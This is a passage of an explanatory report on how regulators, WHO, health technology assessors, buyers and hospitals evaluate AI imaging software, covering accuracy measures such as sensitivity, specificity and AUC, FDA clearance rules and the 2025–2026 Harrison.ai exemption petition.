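# Evidence requirements for approving AI imaging software: published accuracy studies, multi-site use and AUC thresholds

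## Who approves AI imaging software and how its accuracy is measured

AI imaging software analyses medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and gives clinicians a warning flag, a mark on the image or a score. Radiology departments have used such programs for about 30 years. In the older ones, engineers defined by hand the shapes, sizes and textures that counted as suspicious. Most new ones use deep learning, which derives such features from large sets of labelled images, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain on behalf of five radiology societies in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved the first AI imaging program in 1998, for finding masses and specks of calcium on mammograms. In 2022, 87% of the AI devices the FDA authorised were for radiology, according to Samala,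 Drukker and colleagues (2024) in *AI and machine learning in medical imaging*.

Several bodies may have to agree to AI imaging software before it reads a patient's scan. People call each body's decision "approval", but the bodies require the maker to prove different things.

### From market permission to the hospital's own test

Regulators decide whether AI imaging software can be sold. In the United States, most imaging software goes through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the United Kingdom, the product needs a UKCA mark or, until 30 June 2028, a European CE mark, and the maker must register it with the national medicines and devices agency. Regulators assess whether the product is acceptably safe and performs as the maker claims for a stated use. The Royal College of Radiologists' guide for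 hospitals, *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), warns that regulatory approval does not necessarily mean a tool is clinically effective or worth its cost in the place where a hospital plans to use it. The guide also tells hospitals to check that the approved use matches the problem they want to solve.

Some products then seek a listing from an international body, which helps governments and aid funders decide what to buy. The main example is the World Health Organization (WHO) listing for software that looks for tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays. WHO has recommended such software since 2021 for people aged 15 and over, based on accuracy data for three products. New versions and brands soon followed, and in 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit theirs. The Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, tested the products on its own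 validation platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results. WHO announced in June 2025 that six products had met the standard, in a statement reprinted by the European patients' group EATG as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO had earlier set the condition, given in its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, that developers must have no access to the X-rays used in such evaluations.

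A second WHO procedure, prequalification, checks the manufacturer's full file on quality and safety. In 2026, WHO opened a pilot to TB software, but only to products that had already passed the policy assessment (*Prequalification of Medical Devices*). In a draft specification for this procedure, WHO (2024) asked manufacturers for proof of an existing authorisation, such as an FDA clearance summary or a CE certificate, and evidence of safety and clinical performance. It did not ask for evidence of clinical utility, the benefit of using the software to guide treatment in a given population. WHO considers it the responsibility of health ministries and programme managers to show this.

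Health technology assessment bodies, which usually work for public payers, judge whether a technology does enough good to justify using it and paying for it. In England this is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In 2023 it assessed AI software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays ordered by family doctors, found too little supporting data, and advised the health service to use the software only in research or with money from outside the core budget. Products with market permission were still legal to sell. *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-ray*, from Malaysia's Ministry of Health, addresses a similar policy question about whether the country should use such software for early detection of TB.

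Buyers then purchase the software. In a public tender, the buyer publishes its requirements and judges the bids on price and on whether each supplier meets those requirements. In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, the purchasing arm of an international partnership against TB, invited suppliers of TB-reading software to apply for preselection. Applications close on 31 December 2026, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026), and preselected suppliers will be invited to later, restricted rounds. Large buyers also negotiate prices in advance. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) announced agreements on Delft Imaging's CAD4TB and DeepTek's Genki, both among WHO's six, for public and not-for-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries.

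The hospital makes the last decision, based on whether the software works as the maker described with its own scanners, staff and patients. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends testing this in "shadow mode", in which the hospital runs the software in the background on real scans, hides the output from the clinicians treating the patients, and compares it with the radiologists' reports. The hospital can also run the software on old scans of patients now known to have had the disease, to see whether it catches cancers that the radiologists missed or misses cancers that they caught. Samala and colleagues, one of whom works in an FDA research laboratory, explain that this step is needed because a system can pass every conventional test in a controlled setting and still be unready for clinical use.

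Few products go through all five checks. An American hospital can buy a cleared product that has no technology assessment or WHO listing, and a TB programme may rely almost entirely on the WHO listing.

### Triage, detection and diagnosis

Regulators sort imaging software by what it tells the clinician, because a mistake has different consequences in each case.

Triage software flags scans that may show something urgent so that a radiologist opens them sooner. Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, it provides no other information from the image. One version of BriefCase, for example, flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung. If the software misses a case, the scan stays in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, but later.

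Computer-assisted detection software (CADe) marks places on an image that deserve a closer look, such as possible lung nodules on a CT scan. Computer-assisted diagnosis software (CADx) helps the clinician judge what a finding is. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), a lung program that also gives the probability that each nodule is malignant goes beyond detection. Under the US regulations for CADx in cancer, in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the clinician still makes decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

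Even people in the industry can be unsure which category a product belongs to. When the FDA proposed new rules for some detection software, a commenter asked how it would classify three hypothetical products. The agency replied in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) that a program that marks regions during the normal reading was likely CADe, one that gives a numerical disease risk was likely CADx, and one that suggests an order for the reading list was likely triage software.

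The TB software that WHO assesses fits none of these descriptions well. WHO accepts for prequalification only products that replace a human reader, not those that assist one. It also uses "triage" differently, to mean deciding which patients go on to further tests.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the cut-off

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know which patients have the disease. The best available answer is called the reference standard, or ground truth. It may come from a biopsy, later scans or examinations, or a panel of experts who look at the same images. Some of these sources are stronger than others. When the standard is a panel's opinion, a high score means that the software agrees with the panel, including where the panel is wrong. The FDA asks makers to finalize the method for setting the standard before the evaluation begins, and to keep the clinicians who set it out of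 any later study in which clinicians use the software.

Most programs give each scan a score, often from 0 to 100. Suppose that a maker tests its software on 20 scans, and that the reference standard shows disease in ten of them:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| 10 diseased scans | 96, 91, 88, 84, 79, 72, 66, 58, 45, 30 |
| 10 healthy scans | 75, 62, 54, 48, 41, 35, 28, 20, 14, 7 |

The scores of diseased and healthy scans overlap, as they nearly always do, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Someone has to choose the score at which the software flags a scan, called the operating point. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the software flags at that point, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. With a cut-off of 50, the software flags eight diseased scans and three healthy ones (scores 75, 62 and 54). With a cut-off of 70, it flags six diseased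 scans and one healthy one.

| Cut-off | Diseased scans flagged | Healthy scans flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 80% | 70% |
| 70 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60% | 90% |

The software is the same in both rows. Raising the cut-off reduced false alarms, but the software missed two more patients. Which cut-off is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A TB programme that can offer a cheap confirmatory test to everyone who screens positive may prefer the lower cut-off, while a clinic with few follow-up appointments may prefer the higher one.

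### Why the same software raises more false alarms in some places

The positive predictive value, not sensitivity or specificity, measures how likely it is that a flagged patient is ill. It is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all patients tested who have it. At the cut-off of 50, the software flagged 11 scans, of which eight were diseased, so the positive predictive value was 73%. But half of the scans in the example were diseased, a much higher share than in a screening programme.

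Take 1,000 people of whom ten have the disease, and keep the same sensitivity and specificity. The software flags eight of the ten. It also flags 30% of the 990 healthy people, which makes 297. Only eight of the 305 people with a flag are ill, a positive predictive value of 2.6%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

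*From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, gives the test results behind BriefCase's clearance for collapsed lung. The maker tested the software on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them with the condition, and measured a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. That works out to 131 correct flags and 44 false ones, so about three in four flags were right. In a hospital where 2% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about one flag in six right. That may still be tolerable for triage, where a false flag means a radiologist spends a few minutes reading an X-ray out of order, but it would be much harder to accept if each flag sent the patient for a CT scan.

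Because of this dependence, manufacturers do not normally supply false alarm rates for a particular hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises hospitals to estimate the rates themselves in shadow mode. Manufacturers can also adjust a test result to the mix of patients they expect. For example, a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that one mammogram triage product would flag 6.37% of examinations in its intended population at a sensitivity of 84.4%.

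### The ROC curve and the AUC

Each cut-off gives a different sensitivity and specificity, so researchers often want a summary that does not depend on the choice of cut-off. They get one from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, with one point for each cut-off. In the example, the cut-off of 70 gives the point 0.1 across and 0.6 up, and the cut-off of 50 gives 0.3 across and 0.8 up. As the cut-off drops from above the highest score, the curve rises by a tenth at each diseased scan and moves right by a tenth at each healthy one, going from the bottom left corner to the top right.

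The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Ten diseased and ten healthy scans make 100 pairs. The five highest diseased scores (96, 91, 88, 84 and 79) are each higher than all ten healthy scores, which accounts for 50 pairs. The diseased scores of 72 and 66 are each higher than every healthy score except 75, which adds nine pairs each. The 58 is higher than eight healthy scores, the 45 is higher than six and the 30 is higher than four. The diseased scan therefore has the higher score in 50 + 9 + 9 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 86 of the 100 pairs, giving an AUC of 0.86. A tie would count as half a pair. Each counted pair matches one small square, a tenth by a tenth, beneath the stepped curve, so the area equals the probability.

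An AUC of 1 means that the software scores every diseased scan higher than every healthy one, while random guessing would give 0.5. BriefCase had an AUC of 0.969 on its test set. The AUC in the small example is also respectable, yet the software in that example misses four in ten diseased patients at the higher cut-off. For that reason, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends that manufacturers who report a summary of the ROC curve, such as the AUC, also report sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off where a clinician would act.

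### Kinds of accuracy study

All of these measures can come from either standalone tests or reader studies. In a standalone test, researchers run the software on a set of images and compare its output with the reference standard, with no clinician involved. In a reader study, researchers compare clinicians' interpretations of the images with and without the software. Reader studies usually have several readers and many cases, and in the fullest design every reader reads every case both ways. If the two readings happen in separate sessions, the FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between them so that readers do not remember the images.

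Which kind of study matters more depends on the product. When software replaces the reader, as in WHO's TB programme, a standalone test measures the software as it will be used in the clinic. For CADe, a standalone test measures only part of clinical performance, because a radiologist may dismiss a correct mark or trust a wrong one. The FDA lists several factors that affect the outcome, including the number of marks on the image and whether the radiologist sees them during or after the first reading.

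Studies can also be retrospective or prospective. A retrospective study uses archived images, often with a known outcome, and researchers can add extra diseased cases to have enough of them. The FDA accepts such enriched sets but cautions that readers will probably perform differently on them than in ordinary practice. A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, which is closer to real use but requires many patients when the disease is rare. If five patients in 1,000 have the disease, collecting 100 diseased cases takes about 20,000 patients. The Royal College of Radiologists adds that prospective trials are expensive and that their results may apply to a version of the software that the maker has already replaced. Running the software in shadow mode on incoming scans is a modest prospective standalone test that a single hospital can afford.

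Measured accuracy also depends on where the test images come from. Internal testing uses images that developers held back from the collection they trained the software on. External validation uses images from other places or times. Software can do well on the first and badly on the second if it has learned a feature that happened to accompany the disease in the original data. Samala and colleagues mention software meant to judge the severity of COVID-19 that instead responded to the presence of breathing tubes. Testing on held-back images from the same hospitals might not reveal this problem, since the tubes would accompany severe illness there too. The FDA recommends that makers test CADe software on data kept separate from the training data, but such a test is not necessarily external, because both sets may come from the same hospitals.

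Four requirements recur when regulators and buyers assess AI imaging software. A published study requirement means that an accuracy study of the product must have appeared in a journal, where outsiders can examine its methods. A requirement for several institutions may mean that researchers measured accuracy on data from more than one hospital, or only that more than one hospital has installed the product. An operating period is the minimum time the product must have been in routine use. An accuracy floor is the lowest score the regulator or buyer will accept, such as an AUC of 0.8, although two products with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the cut-offs hospitals choose.

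## What regulators require before clearance

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control the FDA needs over them. Class I covers the simplest devices, for which general rules on manufacturing, labelling and problem reports are enough. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding procedure. Most imaging AI is in class II, where the FDA adds testing and labelling requirements, called special controls, for each type of device.

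Any device not on the market before 28 May 1976 automatically falls into class III, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA acts. To avoid premarket approval, the maker of a new imaging program can use the 510(k) procedure or ask the FDA to create a new category for it.

### Choosing a predicate

A maker begins a 510(k) submission by stating the software's intended use, which determines which regulation covers it. The maker then looks for a predicate, an earlier product with the same intended use that is legally on the US market and does not itself need premarket approval. The new product may use different technology if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the maker shows with data that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

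Clearance therefore depends on comparison with an earlier product. The maker of a program that flags collapsed lungs, for example, has to match an earlier triage program but does not have to show that the earlier program got anyone treated sooner. Another company can later use the new product as a predicate, so a long line of products can trace back to the evidence for the first. The special controls limit how far standards can slip, because every applicant has to meet them with its own test data.

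If there is no suitable predicate, the maker can ask the FDA for De Novo classification. Caption Health did this in September 2022 for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request in February 2023 and wrote the new category into the regulations in June 2026 (*Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, Federal Register, 2026). Other companies can now name Caption Health's product as a predicate and file an ordinary 510(k).

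The FDA can also move a whole type of device to a lower class. For nearly 20 years, companies needed premarket approval for CADe software for mammograms, breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. The agency moved these programs to class II in an order published in the Federal Register (2020), and makers have since used the 510(k) procedure for them.

### The four special-control rules

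The special controls for imaging AI are in Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, available online as the eCFR. The three rules for CADx, CADe and triage software date from January 2020. The fourth, added in June 2025, covers software that both finds and characterises abnormalities such as fractures (CADe/x).

| Section | Software | What the maker must demonstrate | Tests named in the rule |
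|---|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | CADx for possible cancers | Clinicians read images better with the software | Standalone test, plus results on readers' performance |
| 892.2070 | CADe, called "medical image analyzer" | Clinicians read images better with the software | Standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable" |
| 892.2080 | Triage | Effective triage, for example faster review of urgent scans | Standalone test |
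| 892.2090 | CADe/x | Clinicians detect or diagnose better with the software | Standalone test, plus results on readers' performance |

All four share much of their wording. The maker must describe the algorithm and its limitations, and must fix the test protocol before testing. The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with a second disease or images from a particular scanner, to give a confidence interval for each. A confidence interval is the range of values that fits the test data reasonably well. The labelling must identify the patients and users the software is meant for, list compatible scanners, and describe situations in which the software may fail.

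The CADe/x rule is stricter than the older ones in two ways. Makers may add diseased cases to the test set only to get enough cases from important subgroups, and otherwise the set must represent typical patients. The readers in the study must also resemble the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a maker that plans to sell fracture software to emergency doctors cannot rely on a study whose readers were bone specialists.

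None of the four rules sets a minimum level of performance. The three rules on detection and diagnosis list suitable measures, including sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve. Some FDA summaries contain numerical performance goals, but these apply to the individual product.

### When a reader study is expected

For triage software, the standalone test is usually the main evidence. The maker has to show that the software is accurate and can save time. In the BriefCase test, the software took 13.1 seconds from receiving an image to sending an alert, according to figures that RAPS reproduces. This doesn't include the time a radiologist took to open the scan. A fast alert will help little if the radiologist on duty is already busy with another emergency or the queue is empty.

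CADe, CADx and CADe/x are harder to test because the maker must show that clinicians do better with them. The usual method is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers interpret many cases. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* lists both a standalone test and such a study for CADx and CADe/x. The main result is often the change in readers' AUC. If radiologists average 0.80 on their own and 0.84 with the software, the maker must show that the 0.04 gain is larger than variation between readers and between cases could produce by chance. For CADx, the reference standard may have to come from pathology or long-term follow-up scans, which makes the cases slow to collect.

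The rules require improved reader performance but do not use the term "multi-reader, multi-case study". The FDA commonly recommends this kind of study as proof, as the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, pointed out to its members. The FDA's guidance on reader studies for CADe is also nonbinding. A maker could in principle propose another method, such as a side-by-side comparison with an earlier version, but reviewers might find it unconvincing after the company has paid for the test.

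The distinction affects cost. The maker of a program that detects one condition needs one set of cases and one set of readings, but the maker of a program that detects 50 may have to show that readers improve on each, including rare conditions for which cases are hard to find. Several companies have therefore sought clearance for only a few findings, which became the main complaint in the Harrison.ai petition.

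### What the public can read

After clearance, the FDA publishes a summary of the submission. It names the predicate, describes the device and its intended use, compares the technology of the two devices and outlines the tests. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), this summary is the main source of information on a product's performance and limitations for most people outside the company. The College's online catalogue of imaging AI starts from these documents. The product's labelling should give a fuller account of the tests, including results for subgroups. Surveys of the public files, discussed in later sections, have found that some files disclose much more than others.

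The FDA has proposed a more uniform format in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, a short standard sheet of facts about an AI model. It was still a draft in October 2026, and the agency listed finishing it among its priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until it is final, makers can treat the sample as a hint about what reviewers would like to see.

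### What the rules do not demand

None of the four rules requires a peer-reviewed paper. The maker sends its results to the FDA, and outsiders may never see more than the summary and the labelling. The rules also do not require a period of use in the United States or abroad before clearance.

The rules also do not require a trial that measures patient outcomes. The triage rule comes closest, since its test must use "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness" of the device. But the rule's example is time to review, which measures the radiologist's workflow. A maker can obtain clearance without showing, for example, that patients with a collapsed lung recover better when someone opens their X-ray ten minutes earlier.

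Evidence from use after clearance is not compulsory either. A commenter on the FDA's proposed CADe rule asked the agency to require makers to collect such data, retrain clinicians periodically and run quality checks, but it refused all three requests. The agency said in its 2020 order that it had received no reports of device problems with these CADe products in the previous ten years, and that the only recall it had classified concerned a product sold without approval. It can still order surveillance of a class II device under certain conditions.

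The absence of reports is only weak evidence that the software is working well. Radiologists who disagree with it usually record their own reading and move on to the next patient. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in 2026 that such disagreements rarely lead anyone to file a report in the agency's database, which relies on complaints and is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. A CADe program could therefore spend years missing more cancers than it did in testing without anyone filing a report.

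Makers may still need publications and a record of use to get paid. US doctors bill for services with codes that the American Medical Association maintains. For its main category of codes, the association looks for FDA clearance where the law requires it, wide adoption and strong published evidence, the College noted in the same letter. So a company can sell a cleared product without a published paper, but few practices may be able to charge for using it.

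### The Harrison.ai petition

On 22 October 2025, consultants at Rubrum Advising filed a petition with the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells imaging AI in more than 40 countries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition proposed a way to avoid much of this procedure. The FDA published a notice of it on 29 December and took comments until 27 February 2026.

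The company wanted a partial exemption from the 510(k) requirement for all four types of software in the table above. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2025), a maker with one cleared triage product could have launched further triage products without a new submission. A maker with one clearance in any of the other three categories could have launched products in all three. For example, a maker with a cleared program for marking lung nodules on X-rays could have sold a program that estimates the probability of breast cancer without the FDA reviewing it first.

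In return, makers would have had to monitor each product's performance after launch, let hospitals export its results, put the instructions for use inside the program, and sell only to sites with a training programme for that device. Users would have needed the skill to read the images without the software. The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so makers would still have had to test their products and keep the evidence, but the FDA would not have examined that evidence before sale. Makers could still have chosen to use the 510(k). The company estimated in its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, that the affected product types accounted for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

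#### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai's main argument was that American radiologists get narrower software than their colleagues elsewhere. According to Carey's summary of the petition in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, makers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few tightly defined tasks. Harrison.ai, for example, has nine FDA clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, while the kind of system it wants to bring to the United States checks for more than 100 findings at once. In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the company called the US procedure "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI".

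The company linked this gap to a shortage of radiologists, which it said could reach 42,000 by 2033. It also said that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Its lawyers argued that the FDA already had the legal power to act, since it had granted partial exemptions in 2018 and could require monitoring after sale as a special control.

These arguments show that US products cover fewer findings, but not that patients fare better in countries with broader products. The company also gains directly from a shorter route to market. The complaint about slowness should be weighed against the FDA's clearance of at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) procedure in 2025 alone.

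#### The radiologists' objections

The two large US radiology societies reacted differently to the petition. The ACR reported its members' worries and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the exemption in some form, but did not ask the agency to reject it.

Many of those members doubted that clearance of one product proves that a company can build a different one safely. They also expected the work of checking new products to fall on hospitals and practices, which receive no payment for it. A large university hospital might test each program itself, but a small community practice would have to rely on the maker's claims. Exempt products would have had no 510(k) summary, so buyers would have lost their main public source of information.

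The College therefore wanted a stricter link between the old product and the new one. It suggested that experience with software for chest CT could count towards software for abdominal CT, but that experience with chest X-rays should not count towards chest CT, where the images and data are quite different. It also warned that companies might seek an easy first clearance just to unlock the exemption for more difficult products. Its other recommendations included a public model card for each exempt product, random audits, and compulsory participation in an independent national registry that compares the software's performance across sites. The College runs such a registry and offered it as an example, so it had an interest in that proposal.

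The ACR made one concession to the company. It wrote that the FDA could consider dropping the requirement to prove improved reader performance, and rely on standalone accuracy, if only clinicians who can read the images unaided may use the software.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the exemption outright, arguing that doctors would have to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence" (RSNA, 2026). It said that radiology AI can fail silently, by missing a finding or placing a scan too low in the queue, and that the review before sale is often where such problems first come to light. A model's accuracy depends on its training data, the patients, the scanner and the clinical setting, so success with mammograms is weak evidence of accuracy on lung nodules. RSNA also considered monitoring after sale still too undeveloped to replace the review.

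#### Why the FDA refused

By law, such a petition counts as granted if the FDA does not answer it within 180 days of receiving it. The deadline in this case was around 20 April 2026, and the agency denied the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed the proposal, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

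The FDA may exempt a class II device only if it finds that a 510(k) is not needed to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers whether the type of device has a history of misleading claims or inherent risks, whether experts understand well what makes it work safely, whether users would notice a harmful change in time, and whether changes to the device could move it into another class. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency considered the exemption contrary to the public interest and beyond its legal power.

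The main disagreement between Harrison.ai and the FDA was over what a clearance proves. Harrison.ai treated it as evidence that the maker is competent. The FDA replied that it clears a device by comparing it with a predicate, which does not show whether the company would follow sound methods for its next product, or whether those methods would suit that product. The agency also refused to treat a clearance for finding abnormalities as experience with scoring abnormalities a doctor has already picked out, or the reverse, because the two tasks need different tests. A company moving to a new disease needs different clinical expertise, another representative set of images and often a different reference standard.

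According to the letter, the FDA had put every 510(k) submission under one product code for this kind of software on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the test methods or results. In many of those cases the maker already had an authorised product of the same general kind.

In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai interpreted the same figure as a sign that the FDA's expectations need a closer look. The figure alone doesn't show whether they do, because a hold may mean that the software performed badly or only that the reviewers wanted further analysis. But it does count against the petition's premise. If experienced companies regularly submit tests that the FDA finds deficient, an earlier clearance is a poor guide to the quality of the next submission.

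The FDA and the company also disagreed about whether radiologists would notice when the software went wrong. The petition said that users can readily detect changes that affect safety by looking at the images. The agency replied that in screening mammography, doctors often need a biopsy to tell whether the software was right to mark a spot. By the time anyone knows the answer, the patient may already have had an unnecessary procedure, or a cancer may have gone untreated.

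Finally, the FDA objected that under the petition each maker would judge the risk of its own product and design a monitoring plan to match, and the agency would have no means of evaluating those plans. The refusal fits awkwardly with the 2020 order, in which the FDA saw no need to require any monitoring for CADe. But in both cases the FDA's main position was that review before sale is what assures safety. Neither decision did much to establish how products perform once hospitals are using them.

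### Change control plans

In place of the exemption, the FDA suggested that companies make more use of predetermined change control plans. Normally, a maker that significantly changes cleared software must submit it again. With a plan, the maker describes the changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them with the original product.

The agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company that expects to retrain its lung-nodule software every year on new images would state in its plan which images it will add, which test set it will use and what result the new version must reach before release. If the new version passes, the company can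 release it without another submission. A change outside the plan may require a new submission, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The rule for Caption Health's type of software requires the maker to document planned changes and their risks. The labelling must disclose that a change plan exists, give a version history and explain how users will learn of each change. A hospital can then tell whether the version it is running is the one it tested. The four rules for CADe, CADx, CADe/x and triage software contain no such requirements.

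Change control plans spare a maker repeated submissions for improvements it foresaw, but the FDA still reviews the first product and the plan in full. Harrison.ai objected that the evidence needed to bring a program that detects many findings to market remains the same. It asked the FDA to accept standalone tests instead of reader studies, give more weight to data from other countries, and count time saved by radiologists as a clinical benefit. It defended standalone tests on the grounds that clinicians check the software's output anyway, but a test of the software alone cannot show how well they check it, which is a reason to require reader studies.

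RSNA thought the plans were a good tool that too few companies used, and asked the FDA to strengthen them and make them mandatory. It also wanted both hospitals and manufacturers to report declining performance to the FDA. Practices often run programs from several companies side by side, and a single manufacturer cannot see how they interact.

### Other recent FDA guidance

The change control guidance came out in August 2025, after the January 2025 draft. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that supports doctors' decisions, allowing some products that give a single recommendation onto the market without review, according to a report from the news site STAT quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Opens Comment on Rubrum Petition to Exempt Much AI from Review* (2025). The change may exempt programs that summarise a radiologist's written findings, but it does not exempt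 software that analyses the images themselves, which US law still treats as a device the FDA regulates.

Generative AI that can write a whole draft report does not fit easily into the four rules, because its output is free text rather than a mark or a score. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Draft guidance is on the agency's list for fiscal year 2027. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given its report-drafting software a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with reviewers and faster handling, but it is not a clearance.

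### The European Union

The European system, which Harrison.ai held up as a model, applies general safety and performance requirements to all devices under the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. It has no predicates in the American sense and no special controls for each type of radiology software. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill the patient. Makers of devices in class IIa or above cannot certify their own products and need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

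The maker's evidence goes into a clinical evaluation under Article 61. The maker must specify and justify how much clinical evidence the product needs, and the notified body checks the justification. The evidence can come from a study of the product, published studies of an equivalent product, or experience after sale. Guidance issued in 2020 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the national authorities, divides the clinical evaluation of software into three steps. For a lung-nodule program, the maker would show that the kind of nodule the program reports is medically relevant, that the program processes the scans correctly, and that its results are accurate enough in the intended patients to be clinically useful.

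A published paper can support a European certificate, but the regulation does not require one. It generally requires a clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices. It also requires a clinical benefit, but the definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so good accuracy can be enough without proof that patients live longer.

After certification, the European rules require more than the American special controls do. The maker must keep its clinical evaluation up to date with data from actual use, and must either plan follow-up studies or justify leaving them out. It must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. Little of this is public, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A hospital may therefore find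 more public test data on the American version of a product than on the European one.

### China

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) bases its requirements on what the software does and how well established its algorithm is. Under its 2021 classification guidance, software that gives advice on diagnosis or treatment, such as identifying a lesion's features, is class III, the highest-risk class, if the algorithm is still immature in medical use. Software that only processes or measures images is class II.

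In 2019, the NMPA's technical review centre published review criteria for decision-support software based on deep learning. In them, the centre advises makers to compare the product with a clinical reference standard in a trial, to use measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the AUC, and to choose trial hospitals other than those that supplied most of the training data. The FDA's four rules contain no comparable advice on choosing hospitals, although a US reviewer can raise the question during review.

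The centre's broader guidelines of 2022 cover an AI device from data collection and labelling through testing to updates. They differ most from the American approach on updates. A change to the algorithm's structure counts as a major update, and the maker must apply to amend its registration. Retraining the same algorithm on more data counts as major only if the measured performance changes significantly. An American company with a change control plan could release some of these updates without applying to the FDA again, because the agency would already have reviewed the method for testing them.

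## Published accuracy studies as a condition of approval

US and European regulators let makers sell imaging AI without a published paper, so the demand for one usually comes from buyers and payers. Moscow's requirements for imaging AI, for example, include articles in ranked journals. The simplest such rule requires one accuracy study in a peer-reviewed journal. Company white papers and test results that only a regulator has seen do not count. The buyer can check compliance in a few minutes by looking up the reference.

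### What reviewers check

Before publishing a study, a journal's editor normally sends the manuscript to outside reviewers, who judge whether the design suits the question, the statistics are sound and the conclusions go further than the results. A reviewer of a study on collapsed-lung software would object if the reference standard was one junior doctor's opinion. But the reviewer would probably not find out that the researchers had dropped 40 blurred X-rays before the analysis, unless they reported it in the manuscript.

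The raw data might reveal such a problem, but reviewers rarely see them. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* surveyed 322 editors of journals in medicine and four other fields. Of the 210 who gave a clear view, 95% would support a reviewer's request for raw data, but some would leave the decision to the authors. Only 12% of the journals required authors to post their data in a trusted repository. About 1% published the reviewers' reports, so readers can seldom tell what the reviewers asked. The survey covered 40 medical journals, and only about a fifth of the invited editors took part, so these percentages are rough.

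Rerunning the software is even harder, because testing a deep-learning model on new images requires the trained model and usually the code that runs it. In *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 268 papers that five leading radiology journals published in 2022. Of the 113 papers presenting deep-learning models, 13 gave readers enough to run the model. One other team had offered its model on request, but when Lee and colleagues asked, the team required an agreement that limited its use. Makers of commercial products have a further reason to withhold the model, since they sell it. Reviewers of a maker's paper therefore usually have to trust the reported scores.

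### Six levels of evidence

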